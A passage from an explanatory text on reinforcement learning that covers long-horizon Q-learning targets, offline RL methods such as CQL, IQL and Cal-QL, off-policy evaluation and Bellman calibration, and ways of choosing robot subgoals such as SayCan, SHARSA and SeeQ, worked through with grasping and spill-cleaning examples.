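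LQL also sets upper limits. If a later recorded action has a value of 0.9 but the best action five steps earlier has a value of only 0.6, LQL lowers the later estimate. This can stop values from growing without limit. In the giant maze, every reward is −1 or 0, so no correct value can be above 0. But with 1-step learning, the average value exceeded 900 in 14 of 15 runs. With LQL, the values stayed in the possible range.

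In the same maze, LQL succeeded 75.7% of the time using stretches of 64 steps, compared with 6.1% for ordinary n-step targets of the same length. Across five other groups of tasks, with agents that chose the best of 16 sampled actions, LQL averaged 71%, compared with 49% for 1-step and 55% for 8-step targets. Training took about 5% longer on average.

The limits hold on average, but LQL applies them to single attempts, which causes errors in random environments. Suppose a grasp is equally likely to lead to a firm grip worth 1 or a loose grip worth 0, so its correct value is 0.5. The lower limit penalizes this value as too low after a firm grip but adds no penalty after a loose one. With equal weights on the 1-step loss and this penalty, the estimate would settle at about 0.67. The upper limit would also wrongly lower the firm grip's value, because 1 is higher than the grasp's value of 0.5.

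Abraham and colleagues prove that these false penalties can't grow without limit as the stretches get longer, but the limit is too high to be very reassuring in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows an average false violation of about 20,000, even though no return can exceed 100. Their experiments are more encouraging. They added random noise to the simulated robots' actions and recorded new data at each noise level, and LQL did at least as well as 1-step learning every time.

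### Extending a target only through good actions

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) decides at each recorded action whether to continue the target. It samples several alternatives, usually four, from a policy that imitates the data. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise the agent bootstraps there. The target is

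Yₜ = rₜ + γV(s′) + γc[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(s′,a′)]

where a′ is the recorded next action, and c is 1 if it passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. Suppose γ = 1, there is no immediate reward and V(s′) is 0.6. If the recorded action is also valued at 0.6 and its own target is 0.9, the new target is 0.6 + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.9. If the recorded action is valued at only 0.2, the target stays at 0.6 whatever happened next.

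On the corrupted combination lock, HQL had a lower error than both 1-step and 64-step learning at every horizon. Xu and colleagues then compared HQL with other methods on six groups of OGBench tasks, using five random seeds. The agents first learned from recordings and then practised in the simulator for a million steps. The table gives average success in percent.

| Method | After the recordings | After practice |
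|---|---|---|
| Q-chunking | 21 | 45 |
| LQL | 34 | 62 |
| HQL | 40 | 74 |
| HQL with chunks | 41 | 81 |

The best ordinary TD method, which used 8-step targets, reached 49% after practice. Much of HQL's success also came from practice, which raised its score from 1% to 87% in a giant maze for a four-legged robot. HQL reached only 28% in the giant humanoid maze, but that isn't comparable with LQL's 75.7%, because Abraham and colleagues used 25 times as much recorded data and longer stretches.

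HQL could use targets of up to 16 steps, but 77% of its targets used one step, 17% used two and none used more than six. The average was below 1.5 steps, too short to remove much of the build-up by itself. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to choosing which targets to extend. Without the comparison, the same method did worst of all on average.

On eight longer manipulation tasks, with time limits of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, HQL with chunks of 25 actions averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. These results come from only one random seed per method.

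Random outcomes should cause less bias in HQL than in LQL, because HQL's comparison depends on the recorded action, not the attempt's outcome. Lucky and unlucky outcomes can both enter the target and cancel on average. However, the formula for accumulated error assumes an environment without randomness, and the combination lock is also deterministic. HQL also relies on the critic to rank actions correctly. If the critic overvalues a bad recorded action, the target continues through it and includes its consequences.

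## Checking and correcting values from recorded data

Many of the agents in those long-horizon tests could practise in the simulator after learning from recordings, which tends to correct values that are too high. When practice is too expensive or dangerous, the agent has only the records of an earlier policy. Learning from these records alone is called offline reinforcement learning. The records show what followed the actions the earlier policy took, but not what would have followed other actions.

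Suppose the bowl robot's records contain only side grasps and grasps from above. A neural network trained on them will still output a value for grasping the bowl by its rim, but the records contain no rim grasps that could show the value is wrong. If the value is 0.9, Q-learning will use 0.9 in its targets for earlier situations, and the policy will shift towards choosing the rim grasp.

In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues measured these errors on three sets of recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. They tested agents that used the lowest value from several critics, the same idea as clipped double Q-learning. With two critics, the predicted values exceeded the actual returns by 3.7 million, 15 million and 26 trillion. With 20 critics, the predictions were still too high by about 24,000, 2,500 and 885,000. Taking the lowest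 value helps only if at least one critic is about right, and none of the critics had evidence about the actions missing from the recordings.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. Suppose the earlier policy used the side grasp on 20 of 100 attempts, with 12 successes, and grasped from above on the other 80, with 16 successes. The average recorded return is 0.28. A new policy that uses the side grasp 90% of the time would have a value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, twice the recorded average.

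Importance weighting gets this answer by counting some attempts more than others. The weight of an attempt is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. A side grasp has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a grasp from above has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the estimate is

(12 × 4.5 + 16 × 0.125)/100 = 0.56

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the robot had happened to use the side grasp 25 times instead of 20, with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 0.69.

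A doubly robust estimate adds a model q(a) that predicts the return of each action. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

estimate = Σ π(a)q(a) + average of w(R − q(A))

Here π(a) is the new policy's probability of action a, A is the recorded action, R is its result and w is its weight. Suppose the model is the over-optimistic critic, which outputs 0.8 for the side grasp and 0.4 for the grasp from above. The first term is then 0.76. The recorded results total 4 less than the model predicts for the side grasps and 16 less for the grasps from above. The correction is therefore −(4 × 4.5 + 16 × 0.125)/100 = −0.20, and the estimate is 0.56.

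The method also works if the model is right and the weights are wrong. Suppose the engineer mistakenly thinks the old policy picked each grasp half the time, which gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2:

| Estimate of the new policy's value (correct answer 0.56) | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Doubly robust, over-optimistic model | 0.56 | 0.66 |

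If both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when either one is small.

In a longer attempt, the weight of the full return is the product of the weights at every step, so ten actions with a weight of 4.5 each would give the return a weight of about 3.4 million. A one-step TD target needs the weight of only one action, but it contains another estimate.

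### Bellman calibration

Van der Laan and Kallus use one-step targets to check a learned value function v. They call it Bellman calibrated for a policy if

v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

where the average assumes that the policy chooses the actions. To check this, an engineer groups together all the situations with the same predicted value and compares that value with the group's average target. If γ = 0, the target is just the next reward, and this is ordinary calibration.

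A value function can be Bellman calibrated and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose the critic outputs 0.5 for two equally common situations, one with an average target of 0.7 and the other with 0.3. Their combined average is 0.5, so the critic is calibrated. Checking each situation separately would reveal the errors, but with camera images the robot may never see the same situation twice. If the engineer groups situations by predicted value instead, they only have to estimate a curve that relates the predicted value to the average target.

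Bellman calibration also differs from calibration against the full return, because its target includes the critic's own estimate at a later step. Suppose γ = 1 and the data contain three situations equally often. In B the robot has a firm grip and succeeds 90% of the time, and in C it has a loose grip and succeeds 10% of the time. Situation A always leads to B. If the critic outputs 0.5 for all three, the average targets are 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. A's target is only 0.5 because it is the critic's estimate for B, which is too low. The three targets average 0.5, so the critic is Bellman-calibrated. But attempts from A actually succeed 90% of the time, so the average return across the three situations is 0.63.

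### How calibration limits the error

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound on the root mean square error of the values:

value error ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The calibration error is the typical gap between a prediction and the average target for its group. The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the predictions, and it measures information that the predictions have lost.

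If the side grasp and the grasp from above are equally common and each is followed by a single reward, then γ = 0 and the factor in front is 1. Both critics from the first section's table then have a value error of 0.2. Recalibration can fix only the over-optimistic critic's error, which is all calibration error, because the base-rate critic's is all refinement error.

The bound is much looser for distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so a calibration error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 1. C is 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of situations in the data unchanged, and it grows if the policy leads to situations that are rare in the data.

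### Iterated Bellman Calibration

The same paper gives a way to correct a value function without retraining it. The engineer needs a separate sample of recorded steps and then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the situations in the sample into bins by their original predicted values.
2. Calculate a target for each step from its reward and the current value of the next situation, with importance weighting or a doubly robust correction.
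3. Average the targets in each bin and make that average the new value for every situation in the bin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new values but the original bins.

The repetition matters because the first targets are computed from uncorrected values. Suppose every step brings a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, so the correct value is 10, but the critic outputs 5 everywhere. The first round raises the value to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the second raises it to 5.95. After 22 rounds it is about 9.5.

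More bins preserve more of the original information but leave fewer records in each. In theory, the number of bins should be close to the cube root of the sample size, or about 10 for 1,000 steps and 100 for a million. The calibration error then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of bins, so reducing it tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data.

Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing the number of bins. It fits a curve that never falls as the original prediction rises, and the flat parts of the curve serve as bins. But these bins can change from round to round, so the proof about value error no longer holds. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore recommend fitting the curve once and keeping its bins fixed.

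They tested the corrections in simulations with four deliberate faults, repeating each test 100 times. The table gives the remaining error as a fraction of the uncorrected critic's:

| Fault in the values | Straight line: value error | Straight line: calibration error | Isotonic: value error | Isotonic: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale and offset | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
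| Training stopped after 4 rounds | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Rewards changed after training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Curved distortion | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Value error is the mean squared difference from the correct values. In the third test, the critic learned from 2,000 old samples, and using 100 recent ones to correct it cut its error by 37%. This suggests that a critic can be updated with little new data after rewards change. In the last test, isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error but reduced the value error by only 8%, because most of the value error came from missing information. All four faults left the critic's estimates informative but on the wrong scale, which is the case the method suits best.

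A test on recordings of the one-legged robot was less favourable. It covered 11 policies and 20 random splits of the data, with a neural network trained for 1,000 updates. The recommended method cut calibration error by 21% to 23%, depending on how the researchers measured it. The squared TD error didn't change, and the error in the policies' estimated returns fell by only about 2%. Straight-line and isotonic corrections could make calibration worse. The researchers calibrated Q on the recorded actions because the recordings covered several of the new policies too poorly for reliable weights.

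If a correction keeps the actions ranked in the same order, it changes the robot's behaviour only when the robot compares a grasp with an outside option.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead calibrate the probabilities that a learned model of the world gives to possible next situations. On a simulated running task, their agent matched the best previous results with half as many samples. They also prove that a calibrated model gives the right value for a policy on average over the situations the policy visits, though not necessarily in each one.

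### Lowering values outside the data

Recalibration starts from a finished critic. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method Kumar and colleagues proposed, changes the training instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

α × (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the recorded actions)

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the new policy prefers and raises those of actions in the records. For a single choice with a table of values, the result is

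Q(a) = target − α[π(a)/b(a) − 1]

where b(a) is how often the recorded policy chose action a. With the records above and α = 0.05, the side grasp gets 0.6 − 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.425 and the grasp from above gets 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.875 = 0.244. The estimated value of the new policy is about 0.41, safely below the correct 0.56, even though the estimate for the grasp from above is too high. Kumar and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee. With a large enough α, the policy's average value is probably not an overestimate, but individual action values can be.

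Too large a penalty can also change which grasp is chosen. With α = 0.1, the side grasp gets 0.25 and the grasp from above gets 0.29, so the worse grasp now has the higher value. The new policy uses the side grasp much more often than the recorded one did, so the penalty lowers its value even though 20 attempts support it.

On the three sets of one-legged robot recordings, CQL's values were too low by 43, 11 and 7. On D4RL, a standard collection of simulated recordings, CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods when one policy had produced the data, and much better than them when the data was mixed. With a mixture of random and expert recordings of the one-legged robot, CQL scored 110.5 and the next best method 11.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. With 1% of the recordings from DQN's training on the Atari game Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012 points and the next best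 method 384. With 10% of the recordings from Asterix, CQL scored 156, lower than an ordinary method's 189.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never uses the value of an action that isn't in the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) first train V(s) to be close to the highest value among the recorded actions. They minimize the square of the difference Q(s,a) − V(s), multiplied by τ if the difference is positive and by 1 − τ if it is negative. The resulting V(s) is called an expectile. It equals the ordinary average when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as τ approaches 1.

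In the bowl records, 20% of the actions have a value of 0.6 and 80% have a value of 0.2:

| τ | V(s) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |

The agent then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′) with the ordinary squared error. Using a separate V keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the estimated maximum over actions. Suppose a grasp leads half the time to a firm grip worth 1 and half the time to a loose one worth 0. The τ = 0.9 expectile of those outcomes is 0.9, but the grasp is worth only 0.5 on average. IQL avoids this error by averaging over outcomes first and applying the expectile only to differences between actions.

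Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp[β(Q − V)]. With β = 10, the robot would use the side grasp about 93% of the time, compared with 20% in the records.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with CQL on D4RL. On nine walking and running tasks, their total scores were nearly equal (692 for IQL and 699 for CQL). On six mazes, where the agent had to join parts of different recorded routes, IQL scored 378 and CQL scored 304, although CQL did better in one of the simplest mazes, by 84 to 62. IQL also trained in about a quarter of the time.

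These results depend on settings that the theory doesn't determine. A higher τ brings V closer to the value of the best recorded action but makes training harder, because fewer records have much influence. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced IQL's total score by 16% and leaving out reward normalization reduced it by 17%. More data may not help much, as IQL's results on the 20-button puzzle showed.

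### Keeping low values usable

Values that are too low can make the robot abandon a good action when it starts to practise. Suppose CQL has pushed its estimate for the side grasp down to 0.1. The robot occasionally tries grasping from above and succeeds 20% of the time, which raises the estimate for that grasp towards 0.2. If that estimate passes 0.1 before the side grasp's estimate has recovered, the robot switches to the worse grasp. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) saw this kind of unlearning in *Cal-QL* when they trained CQL on a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's success rate fell at the start of practice and recovered as its values rose to a realistic scale.

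Their method, Cal-QL, stops CQL from pushing a value below the average return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. In the penalty, it replaces Q(s,a) for the policy's actions with

max[Q(s,a), reference value]

The bowl records have an average return of 0.28, so the penalty stops lowering the side grasp's estimate once it falls below 0.28. An accurate estimate of 0.2 for the grasp from above then can't overtake the side grasp's, but an untried grasp worth 0.4 still could.

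Nakamoto and colleagues call such values calibrated, meaning only that the policy's estimated value is at least the reference value. An estimate of 0.3 for a policy worth 0.56 would qualify, although it would fail an ordinary calibration test.

They compared the methods on 11 simulated tasks. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible score during practice, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score before practice | After practice | Regret |
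|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL's advantage came from practice, since IQL had the higher score beforehand. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, practice lowered CQL's score from 55 to 13 and raised Cal-QL's from 79 to 99. The variety of the data also mattered. In one maze with varied recordings, CQL's values were already above the reference almost everywhere, and CQL and Cal-QL did equally well. When all the recordings followed one route, CQL's performance collapsed at the start of practice and didn't recover.

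Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that practice lowered CQL's score from 23 to 0 in a medium-sized maze, while Nakamoto and colleagues reported a rise from 62 to 98 for the same method and type of maze. Differences in code, settings or data versions may explain the disagreement, but it makes a small advantage in either paper hard to trust.

Cal-QL keeps training on the old records during practice. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that values can diverge if the agent discards those records. To prevent this, its method collects a small number of new attempts with the pretrained policy, then continues with ordinary online learning without a conservative penalty. The new attempts give the critic data on the returns the policy actually gets.

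More recent work tries to make the values less pessimistic from the start. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) combine a conservative penalty with targets that span several recorded steps. These targets pull the estimates towards the recorded policy's values. Kim and Oh report that this reduces excessive pessimism and consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL, and they prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the recorded one. The D4RL tasks are again simulated, and the earlier experiments with long targets are a reason for caution when the recorded policy was poor.

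### Choices the records don't cover

None of these methods can recover the value of an action that nobody tried. Suppose all 100 recorded attempts used the grasp from above, and the new policy uses the side grasp 90% of the time. Any value from 0.02 to 0.92 for the new policy would then fit the records equally well. Importance weighting would give 0.02, because it counts the missing side grasps as failures. A doubly robust estimate with the over-optimistic model would give 0.74, but 0.72 of that would come from the model's prediction for the side grasp.

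A little coverage may not be much better than none. If one attempt in 1,000 used the side grasp, each of those attempts would have a weight of about 900, and a single success or failure could decide the estimate. Engineers often limit such weights. Van der Laan and Kallus capped them at 20 in their simulations, then rescaled them. Here, before any rescaling, that cap would cut the side grasp's average contribution from 0.54 to 0.012, making the estimate steadier but far too low.

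CQL's guarantee doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that the policy uses only actions that appear in the data. In practice, CQL tends to give the missing rim grasp a low value, and IQL never evaluates it. Both are sensible ways to avoid an unknown risk, but if the grasp would succeed 95% of the time, neither method would find that out. In the hot stove effect, an agent likewise fails to learn that an action is good because it has stopped trying it.

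Testing the critic on held-out records won't reveal the gap, since those records have no rim grasps either. Estimates can also be wrong for actions that the records do contain. If a person chose the side grasp only for dry bowls and nobody recorded which bowls were dry, the 60% success rate would be too high for wet bowls, and no weighting based on the recorded information could correct it.

The only way to fill these gaps is to collect new evidence. Fifty trials of a grasp missing from the data would usually put its estimated success rate within about 0.14 of the true value, provided the failures are acceptable.

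## Learning which suggested objective suits a situation

So far, the robot has chosen between movements for a task it was given. In a kitchen, it may also have to choose the task. Suppose a drink has spilled on the counter, and a planner suggests three objectives: fetch the sponge, fetch the towel, or ask a person for help. The robot needs a rule for choosing one of them based on the situation.

This rule is usually a learned function that scores each suggestion based on the situation and a description of the suggestion. The agent takes the suggestion with the highest score. Because the function scores suggestions one at a time, the list of suggestions can be different for every spill. The methods below differ in what they train the score to predict.

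### Copying recorded choices

Imitation trains the function on choices that people made. Its input is the situation and the list, and its target is the suggestion the person picked. The function turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, with each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. It then makes the recorded choice more likely:

score(o) ← score(o) + α(y − p(o))

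Here p(o) is the current probability of suggestion o, and y is 1 for the recorded choice and 0 for the others. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for the sponge, 0.3 for the towel and 0.1 for asking, and the person took the towel. With α = 0.2, the towel's score rises by 0.14, the sponge's falls by 0.12 and the score for asking falls by 0.02. The new probabilities are about 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

This update doesn't use reward, so it would be the same if the person had taken the towel and left the counter wet. A probability of 0.6 for the sponge means that people choose it in 60% of such cases, which may have little to do with how often it works.

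### Learning the reward of each suggestion

A contextual bandit learns from rewards instead. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: the agent picks a machine, sees what it pays, and learns nothing about the others. "Contextual" means that the agent sees the situation before it picks. The input is the situation x and a suggestion o, the target is the reward r, and the update is the running average from earlier with a situation attached:

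Q(x,o) ← Q(x,o) + α(r − Q(x,o))

If the function is a neural network, it can learn from different spills that the towel suits large ones and the sponge suits sticky ones.

The imitator learns from a recorded choice which suggestion the person preferred to all the others, while the bandit learns from a reward only how good one suggestion was. The bandit therefore has to explore, and it can abandon a good suggestion after early bad luck, as in the hot stove effect.

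A bandit also ignores the effect of its choice on later situations. Using the last clean towel might clean up one spill but leave nothing for the next, and the reward for the first spill wouldn't reflect that. Because a bandit ignores later situations, it needs no bootstrapping, so errors can't pass from one estimate to another.

### Objectives that take many steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options in 1999 to handle choices with longer consequences. An option consists of a policy for pursuing an objective, a rule for when to stop, and the set of situations in which the agent may start it. The agent learns Q(s,o), the expected return from starting option o in situation s. If the option runs for k steps and ends in situation s′, the target is

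r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′)

where the maximum is over the options available in s′. The agent then moves Q(s,o) towards this target by a fraction α, as in Q-learning.

Suppose fetching the towel takes 40 steps and wiping with it is worth 0.9, while fetching the sponge takes 10 steps and wiping with it is worth 0.7. Fetching either one earns no reward. With γ = 0.99, the towel's target is 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.60, and the sponge's is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.7, or about 0.63. The sponge is the better choice even though it works less often. With γ = 1, the towel would be better.

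Like action chunks, options need fewer bootstraps than one-step learning, but an option's policy can still react if the towel slips. The agent can also drop an option before finishing it. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that, if the values are correct, an agent that switches options whenever switching has a higher value does at least as well on average as one that always finishes them.

### Values for any goal

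An option needs its own policy and its own entry in the value function, so a newly suggested objective starts with no estimate at all. A goal-conditioned value function avoids this by taking the goal as an input. Q(s,a,g) is the expected return from action a when the agent is trying to reach goal g, and the reward r_g is usually 1 on reaching g and 0 otherwise. The target is

r_g + γ max Q(s′,a′,g)

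unless the agent has reached g, in which case the target is 1. With γ close to 1, the value is roughly the chance of reaching the goal. A network trained on many goals can estimate this for a goal it has never pursued, though the estimate may be poor if the goal is unlike the others.

Most early attempts at a difficult goal fail and get no reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the agent learn from these failures. Suppose the robot tries to put the bowl on the plate but drops it on a cloth. The agent stores the attempt once with the goal "bowl on the plate" and a reward of 0 at every step, and again with the goal "bowl on the cloth" and a final reward of 1. The second copy is valid because the goal doesn't change how the bowl responds to the robot's actions, so only the rewards need recalculating.

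In one test, an agent had to flip bits in a row, one per step, until the row matched a target. It got no reward for partial matches. DQN learned to do this for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelled attempts and up to 50 bits with them. Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, so random flipping would almost never have earned a reward.

Relabelling can make values too high when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a robot tosses a bowl that lands on one of ten mats at random. If the robot trains only on the goal each toss reached, every toss counts as a success, and it estimates the value of tossing for the blue mat as 1 instead of the correct 0.1. If half the training goals are random mats, the estimate is 0.55. Relabelling also requires a rule that can recalculate the reward for the new goal. No such rule exists when the reward is a person's opinion of the result, because nobody can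 say what the person would have thought had they asked for something else.

The scores from these four methods mean different things:

| Method | Input | Target | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Situation and list | The recorded choice | How often people choose the suggestion |
| Contextual bandit | Situation and one suggestion | The reward after the choice | Expected reward from this choice |
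| Options | Situation and one option | Rewards during the option, plus the best later value | Expected return, including later choices |
| Goal-conditioned values | Situation, action and goal | Reward for reaching the goal, or a later estimate | Roughly the chance of reaching the goal |

### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, described SayCan, a system that chose a robot's next step from a list of suggestions. A language model rated how likely the wording of each suggestion was as a response to the instruction, and a learned value function estimated the robot's chance of completing that suggestion from its current situation. The system multiplied the two numbers, and the robot carried out the suggestion with the highest product. The system then added that step to the language model's input and scored the list again.

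For the spill, the numbers might be:

| Suggestion | Language model's score | Estimated success | Product | Product after two towel failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the sponge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fetch the towel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.173 |
| Ask for help | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Ranked by the language model's scores alone, the sponge would come first, even though the robot can rarely pick it up, while asking for help would come first on the success estimates alone. Multiplying the two scores puts the towel first.

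SayCan's success estimates stayed fixed during its tests, but an agent could update them from real outcomes with the usual rule. With α = 0.2, one failure to fetch the towel lowers its estimate from 0.9 to 0.72 and its product to 0.216, which is still the highest. A second failure lowers them to 0.576 and 0.173, so the robot tries the sponge next. If that fails too, the sponge's product drops to 0.144 and the robot goes back to the towel. If every attempt failed, the robot would ask for help only after eight failures, five with the towel and three with the sponge.

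Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with 551 possible suggestions. In a mock kitchen, it planned a suitable sequence of steps for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, SayCan planned suitable steps for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. The estimates helped with the choice, but they came largely from training in a simulator, so these results don't show a robot learning which objectives suit a kitchen by working in it.

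Multiplication also makes calibration more important, because adding 0.2 to every estimate can now change the order. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.3 for the sponge and 0.7 for the towel. The correct products are 0.18 and 0.21, so the towel is better. A critic that adds 0.2 to both chances gives products of 0.30 and 0.27, and the robot picks the sponge.

The product isn't an expected reward, either. If the towel always leaves smears, the robot can still fetch it successfully, so the success estimate will stay high. The language model's score won't change, because it isn't trained on reward.

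### Selecting subgoals by their learned value

SHARSA, the method that did best on the 20-button puzzle, chooses its objectives with a value function that does depend on the final result. Its objectives are subgoals, meaning situations to reach within the next 25 or 50 steps. Park and colleagues train it entirely on recordings, and the resulting agent acts as follows:

1. A policy that imitates the recordings proposes 32 subgoals for the current situation and the final goal.
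2. A value function Q(s,w,g) estimates how good it would be to pass through each subgoal w on the way to the final goal g, and the agent takes the subgoal with the highest value.
3. Another imitation policy chooses a movement towards that subgoal.

The agent goes through these steps again after every movement, so it can change its subgoal before reaching it.

To train Q, the method takes n recorded steps, treats the final situation as the subgoal, and uses the n-step return as the target. This resembles the target for an option, but ends with V(sₙ,g) instead of a maximum. V is an average over the subgoals that the recordings went on to reach, as in Sarsa, so Q estimates the return if the agent pursued one chosen subgoal and then behaved as in the recordings. The agent can do better than that because it chooses again at each step. Leaving out the maximum also avoids maximization bias in the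 training targets. Park and colleagues tried IQL's values, which are weighted towards the best recorded choices, and found that the simpler average was enough to get the best results.

The recordings contain random behaviour with no stated goals, so the method assigns goals afterwards. To train the values, it uses the current situation as the goal 20% of the time, a later situation from the same recording 50% of the time, and a random situation from anywhere in the data 30% of the time. Using later situations as goals is a form of hindsight relabelling, and the random situations include goals that the recording never reached.

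Park and colleagues also tested the two imitation policies without the value function, which shows how much the selection of subgoals adds. Double SHARSA, a further variant, uses a second value function to choose the best of 32 movements towards the subgoal. The table gives success rates in percent at the end of training on 100 million steps of simulated data:

| Task | Imitation only | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
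|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 27 | 53 | 68 |

The gain is largest in the puzzles, which are versions of the game Lights Out. Pressing a button also switches its neighbours, so a good move can make the board look less like the goal. The recorded robot pressed buttons at random, so a policy that imitates it would favour useful presses little, if at all, but the learned values can distinguish useful presses from the rest.

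Selecting by value doesn't always help. With a billion steps of data, SHARSA's success rate with eight cubes fell to 21%, below the 27% for imitation alone. SHARSA was still far ahead of imitation in the two puzzles, at 96% against 5% and 71% against 4%. The 24-button puzzle had five goals, one of which no method in the study reached.

Park and colleagues also tried gradually adjusting the subgoal to increase its value, instead of sampling several and picking one. This did worse, especially in the puzzles. A button is either on or off, so a subgoal with a button slightly more "on" doesn't correspond to any state the robot can reach.

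### Valuing movements within a subtask

On physical robots, learned values have mostly had a smaller role. *SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a value function that outputs the current subtask in words and then scores possible movements for completing it. The value function chooses only the movements, not the subtask.

SeeQ starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on about 40,000 recorded attempts at 131 tasks and then on recordings of each test task. People or other models had divided the recordings into subtasks, such as grasping an object and placing it, and labelled each one. The model learns by imitation to write the label that matches the camera images and the instruction.

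The values come from TD learning, with a reward of 1 when the current subtask ends and 0 before that. The target never bootstraps past the end of the subtask. Test tasks lasted between one and three minutes, but the subtasks averaged 5 to 25 seconds. Each target covers about one second, so a reward has to pass through perhaps 5 to 25 estimates to reach the start of a subtask, instead of 60 to 180 for a whole task.

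During operation, a separate policy proposes eight one-second movement sequences. SeeQ scores them for the subtask it has written, and the robot starts the highest-scoring one. The robot chooses a new sequence every half second, and SeeQ updates the subtask every two seconds. SeeQ writes subtasks and scores movements using shared weights, so value learning might indirectly affect the subtask labels. But training does not directly make a subtask more likely when choosing it led to more reward.

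Singh and colleagues ran each policy 24 times on each of four tasks with two-armed robots. Successes rose from 10 to 22 for hanging a shirt, from 10 to 15 for sealing a lid, from 9 to 17 for packing groceries and from 5 to 10 for taking apart LEGO blocks. The gain of 12 on the shirt task is very unlikely to be luck, but the gains of five on the lid and LEGO tasks could be.

They also compared different value functions on two of the tasks. Each one chose among eight sequences from the same policy, and the table gives successes out of 24:

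| Value function | Hanging a shirt | Packing groceries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Whole task, Monte Carlo targets | 9 | 10 |
| Whole task, TD targets | 12 | 9 |
| Current subtask, Sarsa targets | 13 | 10 |
| SeeQ | 22 | 17 |

SeeQ's targets use the best of eight proposed sequences, while Sarsa's use the recorded one. Shorter subtasks and best-of-eight targets each brought only a small gain alone, but combining them brought a large one.

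The subtask label also mattered. A version that learned subtask values without predicting any label hung the shirt in 8 of 24 attempts, fewer than the policy did with no value function. Training the model to predict the label raised this to 15, and giving the value function the written label raised it to 22. Near the end of a subtask, the robot may need to move in opposite ways in response to two almost identical images, depending on whether it should still be holding the shirt or letting it go.

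In the grocery and LEGO tests, the policy that proposed movements also received a subtask prompt, and a person decided when to move on to the next subtask. SeeQ predicted its own labels without this help, but the robot as a whole did not choose its objectives alone in these tests.

### Where the reward signal enters π\*0.6

In π\*0.6, reward also changes the movements and leaves the choice of subtask alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a robot policy that receives a task such as making an espresso, writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates movements for it. The probability of the whole output splits into two parts:

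log p(subtask, movements) = log p(subtask) + log p(movements | subtask)

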